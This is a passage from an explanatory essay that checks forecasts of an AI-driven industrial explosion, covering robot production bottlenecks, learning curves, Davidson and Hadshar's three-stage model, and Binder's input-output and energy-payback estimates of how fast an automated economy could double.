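The battery figures also weaken the lithium objection to AI 2027. Denain and Rivière put battery output at two billion kilowatt-hours a year. The objection assumed a tenfold increase for a billion robots. Applied to battery output, that would give each robot about 20 kilowatt-hours, enough to run Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, for almost three days at about 0.3 kilowatts. A humanoid that recharged every few hours would need far less lithium, though autonomous trucks would need more. Neodymium, a rare-earth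 metal used in many motors' magnets, may be a bigger worry. A participant in *Once robots can do physical jobs* expected shortages of it, and Denain and Rivière's count of finished motors does not show how quickly the supply of magnets could grow.

Reducer makers can expand fairly quickly. The gears must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms of a chip plant, and Chinese suppliers are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock. The number of robots this output could supply depends heavily on the design of their hands. The current Optimus has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and if other makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple. Robots in warehouses and light manufacturing can often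 use simple grippers instead.

Denain and Rivière consider a demand shock at the end of 2027, when humanoid output might be 200,000 a year. If output then grew at historical rates, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for limits on factories and parts, they call 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while anything above 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Reuters cites a Bank of America forecast of 1.2 million for 2030, slightly below the clearly achievable range.

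On this estimate, human managers might raise output to nearly 12 million humanoids a year about three years after the shock. AI 2027's special economic zones reach that rate in roughly half a year. If superintelligent managers worked five times as fast, as AI 2027 assumes for factory conversions, the three years would shrink to about seven months, and the two forecasts would nearly agree. But gear makers and their suppliers would have to speed up fivefold, as well as the plants that assemble the robots.

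### Todd's estimate

Todd reaches much larger numbers by assuming that robots will become cheap and that car factories will make them. He starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000 and applies a learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For solar panels, that percentage was about 20%. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in cumulative production, or ten doublings, would cut the robot's cost to 11% of its starting level (0.8^10), a little over $10,000.

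That is about what a car costs to manufacture, but a humanoid uses a tenth as much material, so Todd thinks the eventual cost could be $1,000. He doubles this to $2,000 because precise hands may remain hard to make.

The result is very sensitive to the learning rate. Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. Ten doublings would bring the price down to $60,000 at a 5% learning rate and $600 at 40%.

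A robot that costs $10,000 and works around the clock for three years costs about 40 cents an hour in hardware. Todd adds roughly the same again for maintenance, and 3 cents for electricity. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects that to become negligible within six years because the computing needed for a given task falls about threefold each year. The total would then be under $1 an hour, and perhaps 20 cents for a $2,000 robot. Even the $60,000 robot would cost only about $5 an hour, so the case for huge demand doesn't require a steep learning curve, though it does assume that the robot can do the job and lasts three years.

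Todd uses weight to estimate how many robots car factories could make. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If the factories converted at 50% efficiency and each robot weighed 80 kilograms, they could make about 840 million robots a year, which he rounds to a billion. He thinks the conversion might take less than five years. Without converting car factories, raising output from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year, or 44 years at 30% annual growth, a rate that many large companies have sustained. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the process 2 to 10 times faster than in the past.

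The weight comparison shows that bulk materials and factory space are not the problem. By Todd's arithmetic, 12 million humanoids a year would use 1.4% of the world's car-making capacity. But the comparison leaves out the shortage of reducers. A billion humanoids would need 2,000 times the current supply. His five-year figure would also require output to grow about ninefold every year from its 2025 level, twice the fastest rate in the wartime data. The comparison is therefore more useful for estimating how many robots the car industry could eventually make than how soon it could make them.

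### How far away a million a month is

A million robots a month is 12 million a year, about 750 times humanoid output in 2025. Reaching that level would take 9.6 doublings. The table gives the same calculation for the other robot types whose output is still below 12 million a year.

| Starting point | Increase needed | Doublings | Time at the current trend | Doubling time needed to get there in three years |
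|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 750-fold | 9.6 | 4.8 years | 3.8 months |
| Quadrupeds | 148-fold | 7.2 | 6 years | 5 months |
| Robotic arms | 21-fold | 4.4 | 36 years | 8.2 months |

Newer figures for humanoids give a similar result. Output in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to 64,000 a year, which is 7.6 doublings short of a million a month. If output doubled every six months, it would reach that level in spring 2030. Reaching it by the end of 2028 would require doubling every 3.7 months.

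If current trends continued, humanoid output would be the first to reach 12 million a year, although it is the furthest from that level today. Output of robot arms is the closest but would not reach it until the 2060s. The humanoid trend probably overstates future growth, for the reasons above, while the trend for arms probably understates it because it describes a mature market for machines that can do only a few jobs. If a demand shock cut the doubling time for arms to 10–16 months, their output would reach 12 million a year in about four to six years.

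The choice of base also depends on what the forecast counts. AI 2027 defines robots broadly, so arms are a fairer starting point than humanoids. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts 2025 sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000. Adding these to the arms means output would have to rise 14- or 15-fold to reach the target. The broadest definition would also include robot vacuum cleaners. By that definition the world passed the target long ago, since it makes nearly three million wheeled robots a month, but making vacuum cleaners has not started an industrial explosion.

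### Robots made and work done

As the example of vacuum cleaners shows, the number of robots is a poor measure of how much labour they can replace. Most industrial robots do one task in a fixed place. Epoch AI describes an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. It does that job very well, but a million more could not build a new factory, because someone would still have to lay the cables, fix the machines and deal with anything that arrived damaged.

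Humanoids could in principle do those jobs, but for now they do little useful work. Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics told Reuters that carmakers are testing them in single or double digits per plant, and that research institutions and companies collecting training data bought many of those sold in 2025. The federation reports that most current uses are specialised and often require a person to control the robot remotely. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, quotes an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

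Dexterity, reliability and software can affect the value of a robot fleet more than several doublings of output. If each robot replaced five workers, as in the earlier example, 12 million robots would replace 60 million people. If they worked at half human speed, they would replace 30 million, and if they also spent half their time under repair, 15 million. If each needed a full-time remote operator, they would save no labour, though they might still be useful in dangerous places.

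Better software could also make the amount of work robots do grow faster than their number, because a company can send an update to every robot it has already sold. Denain and Rivière point out that software has often made up for limited hardware, as when the company Physical Intelligence got simple grippers to do high-precision tasks. Such a breakthrough would immediately make existing robots more productive, and could also create the demand shock that their forecast assumes.

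## Davidson and Hadshar: robots that build robots, in three stages

Denain and Rivière estimated how fast people could expand robot production without help from the robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought, considers what happens when robots do help. An industrial explosion is accelerating growth in physical production once robots and factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would at first double in about a year, and eventually in weeks or days. They published the paper as a rough research note and warned that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

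### Why industry would start later and more slowly

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to speed up its own development before it speeds up industry. Office and research tasks are easier to automate than physical work because they involve no physical frictions. Documents and meeting notes also already record how people do these tasks, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect industry to grow more slowly than AI once it starts. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while they guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double. These ranges overlap, so the comparison is weak evidence. Their better argument is that a company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect humanoid design would still need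 years to build millions of robots.

### People directed by AI

In the first stage, AI does the planning and people do the physical work, much as in the first zones of AI 2027. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, which they get from three factors:

- Better workers (about 2). Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
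- Better-run firms (about 3). Research on firms implies that one two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive.
- More manual workers (about 2), as people whose office jobs have disappeared move to physical work.

The product is 12, which they round down. The first two factors come from data on how much people and firms differ, but those data do not show that advice from an AI would close the gap. The third factor, a doubling of manual workers, is the most doubtful. It could happen in a rich country where most people work in offices, but most people worldwide already do physical work, so there are too few office workers to double the manual workforce. Without this factor, the gain is sixfold.

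Multiplying the factors also ignores the shortage of machines. In the worked example from the first section, four times as much effective labour using the same machines yields only 2.5 times the output, and tripling that for better management brings it to 7.6 times. But a comment under *The industrial explosion*, the paper's online version, relays David Manheim's objection that the estimate for workers assumes a normal distribution. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, AI direction could add much more.

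The gain from the first stage happens only once, but it could still produce a few years of explosive growth with hardly any new robots. A tenfold rise in output is growth of 26% a year if spread over ten years, or 58% a year over five.

### Robot factories and the one-year doubling time

People can work only so efficiently, so further growth requires machines that replace them. Davidson and Hadshar expect this second stage to arrive gradually, with people keeping the tasks they are relatively best at until robots do everything better. A network of factories, rather than any single robot, would reproduce the robots, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Many early robots might be humanoids, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but later robots could take other forms.

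The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast self-copying robots could double in number with today's physical technology.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares the value manufacturers add each year with the value of their physical capital. US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital (the paper gives both figures in billions, but the ratio is the same). If all of that added value went into new factories and machines, manufacturers could duplicate their capital in 2.1 years. Building quickly costs extra, and human labour makes up roughly half the cost of new capital, but Davidson and Hadshar think running factories day and night would more than make up for the labour. They then divide the doubling time by two to four to account for better management by AI, which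 gives six months to a year.

The two-year figure is fairly consistent with the growth equation from the first section. With everything reinvested and 5% of machines wearing out each year, the equation gives growth of 43% a year and a doubling time of 1.9 years. However, like AI 2027's car-factory calculation, the figure leaves out the industries that supply the factories. The factor of two to four is a judgement, and it refers to "superhumanly smart" AI managers, whereas Davidson wrote in the comments that the paper assumes AI only at the level of top humans. Without this factor, the robots would double every two years, which is still explosive growth of 41% a year.

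The second method resembles the robot-earnings calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. A $100,000 humanoid that does the work of six $40,000 labourers pays for itself in five months. But Davidson and Hadshar also account for the cost of factories. The price of a robot today includes only a small part of that cost, because the factory's owner spreads it over perhaps ten years. If the number of factories has to double in one year, the price of the robots made that year must cover a whole new set, and this part of their cost rises tenfold.

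The effect of the correction depends on the share of a robot's price that pays for the factory. If the share is a fifth, the doubling time rises from five months to 1.1 years. If it is half, the doubling time is a little over 1.5 years, and if it is the entire price, two years. These figures agree with Davidson and Hadshar's own range of one to two years. They then halve the range, assuming that office work accounts for half of a robot's cost and that AI would do it almost for free.

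Both methods therefore start with a doubling time of one to two years and reach "a year or less" only after adding a speed-up from AI. The appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years", so one year is closer to the fast end of what the arithmetic supports than to the middle. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, also estimates roughly one doubling a year in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), using data on US industry.

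### How growth would accelerate

If robots become twice as easy to make, the same stock of robots can build twice as many each year, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves to estimate how soon this would happen. They found no trustworthy curve for robots, so they rely on curves from other industries.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
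| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy measure doublings of cumulative research spending instead of production. To apply them to robots, Davidson and Hadshar assume that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. They conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

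If the growth rate doubles after five doublings of the stock, the equivalent learning rate, the measure Todd used for robot prices, is a 13% fall in cost per doubling. Three doublings correspond to about 20%, the rate for solar panels. One doubling corresponds to 50%, which is above the 5% to 40% range Todd reports, so the fast end is very optimistic. At a 5% learning rate, the growth rate would double only after 13 or 14 doublings of the stock.

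The table starts from a doubling time of one year. Each doubling then takes 50% less time than the one before in the fast case, and 13% less in the slow case.

| Doubling | Fast: time taken | Fast: years since start | Slow: time taken | Slow: years since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 1.0 | 12 months | 1.0 |
| 2nd | 6 months | 1.5 | 10.4 months | 1.9 |
| 3rd | 3 months | 1.75 | 9.1 months | 2.6 |
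| 4th | 6.5 weeks | 1.88 | 7.9 months | 3.3 |
| 5th | 3.3 weeks | 1.94 | 6.9 months | 3.9 |
| 6th | 11 days | 1.97 | 6 months | 4.4 |
| 11th | 9 hours | 2.0 | 3 months | 6.0 |

If the pattern continued indefinitely, the fast sequence would fit infinitely many doublings into two years and the slow one into 7.7 years, so something must stop the acceleration before then. But even in the slow case, the stock grows to 32 times its original size in less than four years and is by then doubling every six months.

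AI 2027 relies on this kind of speed-up when its zones spread over the oceans, but the speed-up would probably come too late. The scenario has only fifteen months for the whole expansion. Bringing the doubling time down from 7.6 months to the five and a half weeks needed would take about a year even in the fast case, and about four years in the slow case.

A commenter on the paper's online version thought superintelligence should learn faster from each robot it builds, and so have a steeper learning curve than people. Davidson initially replied that this would be a one-time gain. If AI learned ten times as much per robot, it would reach a given doubling time with a tenth as many robots, then continue along the same curve. If cost halves with every three doublings of the number of robots built, that gain would cut a one-year doubling time to between five and six months. The commenter answered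 that ten-year-olds building robots would not just need ten times the practice, and Davidson agreed that they might get stuck. He conceded that people might reach a plateau where superintelligence would keep improving, and that a better way of organising research could look much like a steeper curve.

### Machines as small as cells

Davidson and Hadshar's third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures within physical limits. They expect small machines to be faster because small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and because a small object has more surface area relative to its volume, so it can take in material more quickly. They don't describe such a machine or estimate when one might exist.

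In the comments, Davidson allowed for some chance that AI would skip a stage and go straight from human labour to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology. One reader had proposed engineering insects that double every two days. In 100 days, a gram of them could in principle grow to the mass of ten billion 100-kilogram robots, and the insects would then merge into large working bodies. Davidson doubted that anything in nature merges like this, and noted that larger and more sophisticated organisms take longer to reproduce.

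Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate the top speed of self-copying machines. Some bacteria double every ten minutes, according to BBC Science Focus' *Which living thing grows the fastest?*, but bacteria may be too simple to rebuild an economy, so the pair look at animals with brains. A fruit fly matures in seven days in warm conditions and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become about 200 in eight days, a doubling time of just over a day. Rats, their more conservative example, can double in about six weeks.

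The paper presents days or weeks as an upper bound on speed. A commenter objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design, so machines might do better, and Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was wrong. Fruit flies show that complicated things can copy themselves in days, but they produce only more fruit flies. The true limit for machines could be faster than a fruit fly, or slower if nothing that reproduces so quickly can also build steel mills and chip plants.

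### Repaying the energy in the panels

Another commenter argued that energy limits how fast a solar-powered factory can copy itself. The factory has to collect enough energy to make the panels for its copy, which takes as long as the panels' energy payback time. The commenter cited published estimates of one to four years for solar panels and about half a year for a wind turbine in Brazil. Batteries for nights and cloudy weather would add to the time. The commenter concluded that a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself, and probably several.

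The limit is a little looser than that, because new panels can immediately help make more panels. The continuous growth rate can't exceed one divided by the payback time, so the shortest doubling time is the payback time multiplied by ln 2 (about 0.69). Payback times of one to four years give minimum doubling times of 0.7 to 2.8 years.

Another participant replied that nothing in physics requires panels to take a year, since plants such as duckweed double much faster on sunlight. Salk Institute researchers describe duckweed as the fastest-growing plant known (Salk Institute, 2021). The first commenter accepted that payback times could fall a lot, but expected the improvement to stop when panels became too flimsy to survive a windstorm.

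Binder investigated this trade-off between speed and durability in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*. He calculates that electricity generation with today's solar panels has a payback time of 1.6 years, the longest of any industry he lists. That rules out doubling times shorter than 1.1 years, so the objection is serious for current technology.

But most of the material in today's panels is there so that they last for decades. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only needs to last longer than it takes to copy itself, so Binder designed one to last a year. It is a plastic film weighing 100 grams per square metre, which robots would roll out over the ground and staple down. Each square metre takes 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, so it produces that much energy in 1.2 days. The whole system, including cables, power converters, batteries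 and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, takes 10.4 days to produce the energy used to make it.

The factories that make all this also take energy to build. Normally, a smelter spreads the energy of its own construction over decades of output. If the economy grows at a rate λ per day, the average machine is only 1/λ days old, so its output so far has to repay much more of that energy. For the system with batteries and the long transmission line, Binder's limit is

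λ × (10.4 + 154λ) = 1.

The second term is the energy needed to build the factories. The number 154 depends on how long each kind of machine must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it, which is 16 days for an aluminium smelting cell. Solving the equation gives growth of about 5.4% a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. The doubling time would be seven days if building factories took no energy, and it rises to 16 days after allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build plants. Binder's four versions of the system have doubling times of 9 to 23 days, which stay at about a month or less even with a twelve-day delay at every link in the supply chain.

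These are engineering estimates, and some of the hardware is unproven. Binder used Anthropic's AI model Claude to work out the lightest plant for each of 36 processes. Today's aluminium equipment takes 2.4 times as long as Binder's designs to handle as much energy as went into building it, and today's copper refining equipment takes 3.4 times as long. These gaps are large but believable for equipment built to last one year. The battery design needs a catalyst that works for a year, but researchers have run the catalyst for only hundreds of hours.

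Improving the chemistry of materials production would help less than making panels thinner. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice that minimum. If every material were produced with the minimum energy, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4, not counting factories.

Single-celled organisms build about a ten-thousandth of a gram of new mass per joule, according to *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025). That works out to 10 megajoules per kilogram, close to Binder's figure of 13 for steel. Bacteria grow fast because their food contains energy that something else has already collected, so an economy that has to gather its own sunlight can't match their speed. At that yield, a bacterium that doubles every ten minutes takes in over 11 kilowatts per kilogram of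 its own mass, nearly 30 times what Binder's film delivers per kilogram.

Binder concludes that nothing like algae could power a real economy. Algae collect their own light, and the fastest double every couple of hours, but he points out that they can't generate electricity, hold a stable large structure or move energy over long distances. This counts against AI 2027's picture of a robot economy that grows like algae. Nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across the country would face the same costs as his solar design. If it did everything locally, he can't rule out energy production doubling in several days.

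The rest of the economy could still grow more slowly than its power supply. Binder calculates that with today's technology, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate by only about 30%, because the industries that make machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains than solar film, and he finds their limits harder to work out from physics.

### Sunlight, heat and minerals

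Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit the number of robots before raw materials do. They suppose that robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 500 times the energy people use now. At 100 watts each, roughly what a human body uses, that would power 100 trillion robots, or about 12,000 per person. Binder's figures suggest this estimate is somewhat high. Covering all the world's land with his panels would yield six petawatts, but the robots would need ten, so some panels would have to be at sea.

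Fusion would not remove the limit, because all the energy that robots use ends up as heat. Davidson and Hadshar warn that Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced much more energy than it receives from the sun. Even ten petawatts of fusion power, far below that level, would warm the planet by roughly 5°C, ignoring climate feedbacks. Solar panels add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway.

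Some minerals could run short early. Binder estimates that his design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, less than three doublings from today's 18. Seawater contains more iodine, and other panel designs might avoid caesium. Tin would become a problem at around 1,000 terawatts, and copper only once panels covered most of the land. At Binder's maximum speed of one doubling every 16 days, the 8.4 doublings from 18 terawatts to six petawatts would take only four and a half months.

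Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined better. A commenter replied that a shortage of land held back growth for most of human history. The economy has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 in the last 10,000 years, so the commenter would be surprised if shortages stopped the next tenfold increase, but not especially surprised if they stopped growth somewhere in the next thousandfold increase, which is only ten doublings. That seems a fair reading of the record.

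### Weekly doublings

Davidson and his Forethought colleague Will MacAskill discussed the case for weekly doubling times, and the limits from natural resources, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeCast*. The 2025 paper projects that industry will reach about that speed before it fills the planet. It extends the learning curve from the fewer than 100,000 humanoids made by then to 100 trillion, a billionfold increase. Even if cost halves only once every five doublings of cumulative production, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few days. If cost halves every three doublings, it would fall to a few hours. If cost halves with every doubling, it would fall to less than a second, which suggests that these curves should not be extended so far.

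The doubling times depend heavily on the starting number. Robots consist of motors, gears and metal parts that factories have mass-produced for decades, so much of the easy learning has already happened. If the curve starts from the equivalent of a billion robots instead, the stock could grow only 100,000-fold before reaching the limit. The middle learning curve would still bring the doubling time down to about eight days, but the slow one would bring it down only to around five weeks. Weekly doublings therefore require every kind of machine to improve at least as fast as solar technology has, and for far longer. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a single type of equipment with a worse curve could hold back the rest.

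The evidence is weaker for shorter doubling times. National statistics support a starting point of about two years, and learning curves from other industries support some acceleration after that. For doubling in weeks, Binder's calculation shows only that power supply need not prevent it. The argument that whole factories could copy themselves that fast rests on the analogy with flies and rats.

A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. It may be less likely if people prefer to spend the output. Davidson noted in the comments that his and Hadshar's analysis implicitly assumes owners reinvest everything, while people today consume about 80% of output and reinvest 20%. If that continued, every doubling would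 take five times as long. A one-year doubling time would become five years, which is growth of 15% a year and half the threshold for explosive growth. The fast sequence in the table would then take ten years instead of two, and the slow one almost forty.

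## Estimating the growth limit of an automated economy from input-output tables

Davidson and Hadshar's two-year doubling time for manufacturers' capital leaves out the mines, power stations and builders that supply the factories. Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), includes them. In Part 1, Binder calculates that US industry could double in roughly a year if machines did all the work and every industry kept its 2017 production methods.

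This maximum is the economy's self-reproduction rate, the fastest it can grow if it reinvests all net output. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it.

### A two-industry example

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and the US government still surveys businesses every five years to compile the tables. To calculate growth, Binder also needs to know how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

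Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, robots do all the work for free, and nobody consumes anything.

| Per dollar of yearly output | Steel industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Machines owned | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Machines worn out each year | $0.20 | $0.10 |

If the machine industry makes $100 of machines a year, it uses $40 of steel. The steel industry has to make $50, because it uses a fifth of its own output. Each industry then owns $100 of machines. $20 of this $200 stock wears out during the year, so the $100 of new machines increases it by $80, or 40%.

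That rate depends on having the right mix of industries. If steelmakers owned $150 of the machines and machine makers only $50, there would be plenty of steel, but growth would fall to 15% because only $50 of new machines would be built. The opposite imbalance would also reduce growth to 15%, because the machine makers would run out of steel. Working hours matter even more. If every plant ran twice as long, the economy could produce the same output with half the machines, and it would grow 90% a year.

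For any number of industries, let x be the list of their yearly outputs. A is the table of inputs per dollar of output, D is the capital that wears out each year, and B is the capital that each industry owns. All output must become an input, replace worn-out capital or add new capital:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

In the example, the line for machines is 100 = 0 + 20 + 200g, so g is 0.4. With hundreds of industries, a computer finds g and the best mix of outputs together. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, only one growth rate goes with a mix in which every industry has positive output. Every industry then grows at the same rate, so Binder can measure growth in physical output without choosing a weight for each product, which a GDP calculation requires.

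### The result for the United States

Binder's tables cover 398 industries, which own about $27 trillion of equipment and structures. He adds $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities. Equipment typically wears out at 10–20% a year and structures at 2–4%.

The robots and servers that replace workers also cost money. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body does the physical work of about four full-time employees, and that a data-centre server does the cognitive work of 130 and costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years.

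| How long plants run | Labour is free | Robots and computing at Binder's prices | Robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current hours and output | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Full capacity on current shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Around the clock, as in wartime | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week, with no stoppages | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Binder expects an autonomous economy to run its plants somewhere between the wartime level and nonstop. He then doubles the capital that mining needs and adds average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The doubling time becomes 1.2 years at wartime hours and nine months with nonstop production, which is annual growth of about 80% to 160%. (Binder gives these as continuous rates of 0.59 and 0.95 a year. A continuous rate of 0.69 means doubling every year.)

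This is close to the estimate in *The industrial explosion*, but Davidson and Hadshar reached theirs only by assuming a large speed-up from AI management. Binder estimates faster growth even at current working hours, probably because his mix of industries includes more construction and machinery, which need less capital per dollar of output than refineries or chemical plants. Construction grows from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robots and data centres together make up less than 2%.

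Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables. Doubling times with free labour range from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are unreliable. He found no reliable data for China, but expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

Several of Binder's assumptions are conservative. Technology stays fixed apart from automation, the average plant never matches the best, and humanoids replace workers even where a specialised machine would be cheaper. Other assumptions raise the growth estimate. The economy reinvests everything, AI can already do every job in production, and doubling all capital always doubles output, however crowded the sites become.

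In 1945, Leontief used input-output tables to project US steel requirements for 1950 and was accurate to within a couple of percentage points, as Binder notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. But Leontief was forecasting a fairly ordinary economy five years ahead. In Binder's projected economy, the machinery industry has 16 times its present share of output, and nobody has tested whether today's input requirements would hold with such a different mix of industries.

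In Binder's own table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing cuts the growth rate by about 40%, though he writes in that article that it would not affect growth significantly. His computing costs also depend on how much processing power would match a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span four orders of magnitude. In an online comment as djbinder, he conceded that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, though he doesn't expect them to stay that high for long.

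### Construction time and regulation

A delay between making a machine and using it slows growth because the economy keeps expanding in the meantime. Suppose each dollar of capital produces a dollars of new capital a year, which enter use τ years later. Capital entering use today then comes from the smaller stock that existed τ years ago, so

g = a × e^(−gτ).

If a is 0.8, a half-year delay lowers the growth rate from 0.8 to 0.59, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.38. Delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. If a doubles to 1.6, growth rises by about 65% with a half-year delay but only 44% with a two-year one.

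The full model is less sensitive to slow construction because structures make up only about half the capital. Materials also arrive throughout the project, so the average wait is only about half the construction time. The table assumes wartime hours, Binder's labour costs and a delay of about five weeks for equipment.

| Construction time | Average wait | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.92 years |
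| 6 months | 3 months | 0.99 years |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1.05 years |
| 2 years | 1 year | 1.17 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 1.44 years |

Most factories take one to two years to build. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replaces the uniform delays with separate ones for each industry. He removes all time spent on regulation and assumes that builders match the fastest demonstrated projects. Under these assumptions, the economy doubles in almost exactly one year, before accounting for costlier mining.

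Slow permits alone would probably have little effect on this. A firm can apply for a permit before it commits any steel or machinery, so waiting for approval ties up less capital than a construction delay of the same length. This supports the claim in Moorhouse's summary of his interview with Binder that output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. The argument doesn't apply to rules that ban or cap construction.

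### Changing how industries produce

A common objection to input-output models is that they fix the recipe for each product. In such a model, steelmakers use the same inputs in the same proportions even if prices change enormously. Binder agrees that this is unrealistic, but argues in Part 3 that it makes his estimate too low, because firms designed today's methods around human workers and low interest rates.

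For example, an automated economy would put up less durable buildings and replace them more often. Suppose a company can build one for $100 that loses a thirtieth of its value each year, or one for $80 that loses a fifteenth. At an interest rate of 5%, the durable building costs $8.30 a year in interest and depreciation, and the cheaper one costs $9.30. In an economy that doubles every year, money could earn 69% a year elsewhere, so the durable building would cost $73 a year and the cheaper one $61.

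Binder estimates that shorter-lived assets could raise the continuous growth rate from 0.68 to a little under 0.85 a year and shorten the doubling time from twelve months to about ten. About half of the gain comes from structures. But the estimate relies on limits for how much cheaper each kind of asset could become, and the AI model Claude supplied those limits without measurements to support them.

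Binder is more confident about the savings from removing people. Automated firms would not need offices, payroll departments, staff car parks or driver's cabs. Cutting these gives a growth rate of 0.88 without any change in asset life. Better management would add less. The best tenth of plants get at least 50% more output from their inputs than the average plant, but he assumes that AI could close only about a third of that gap.

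Older production methods could also be useful again. US industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed for each ton of steel. As a result, the self-reproduction rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947. Robots and computing would cost about 8% of today's wages, so a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little machinery might suit a robot economy better than a modern mill. Binder found 97 products he could compare across five sets of US tables between 1947 and 2017, and used a computer to choose the cheapest production method for each.

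| Changes to production | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the shortest construction delays | 0.68 | 12 months |
| No provision for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also better management, shorter-lived assets and more labour in place of capital | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| No provision for people, plus older recipes for the most comparable products | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Older recipes for all 97 products, with better management and shorter-lived assets | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

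After these changes, Binder estimates an overall doubling time of four to eight months. The figures near eight months are much better supported. Goods such as electricity and aluminium are the easiest to compare across decades because he can count them in physical units, but the fastest results also require him to compare machinery by its inflation-adjusted price.

A reader who had done a similar calculation for a machine shop thought even this was too slow. He argued that most industrial processes run five times faster when everything is five times smaller, and estimated a doubling time of about five weeks. He noted that ovens and electric motors don't scale this way, and that a miniature economy would eventually have to build full-sized goods.

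### Starting an autonomous sector

The self-reproduction rate applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries, and today's US economy makes far too few machines. Binder estimates how long the change would take in Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, beginning with a simple model. Investors set up an autonomous sector with capital K, which reinvests all its net output and so grows at the rate g. The old economy also supplies it with new capital worth I each year:

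dK/dt = gK + I.

If I is constant, the quantity K + I/g grows at exactly the rate g, because its yearly increase is gK + I, or g times K + I/g. A sector that starts from nothing begins with K + I/g equal to I/g, so after t years

K = (I/g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Dividing the first equation by K gives the sector's growth rate at any moment, which is g + I/K. Outside supplies add a lot when K is small and almost nothing when it is large. Starting from a stock K, the time to the next doubling is

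(1/g) × ln(1 + gK/(gK + I)).

For a sector that would double every year without help, this gives the following times.

| Sector's own reinvestment compared with outside supplies | Time to next doubling |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 6.5 weeks |
| Equal | 7 months |
| 10 times | 11.2 months |
| 100 times | 11.9 months |

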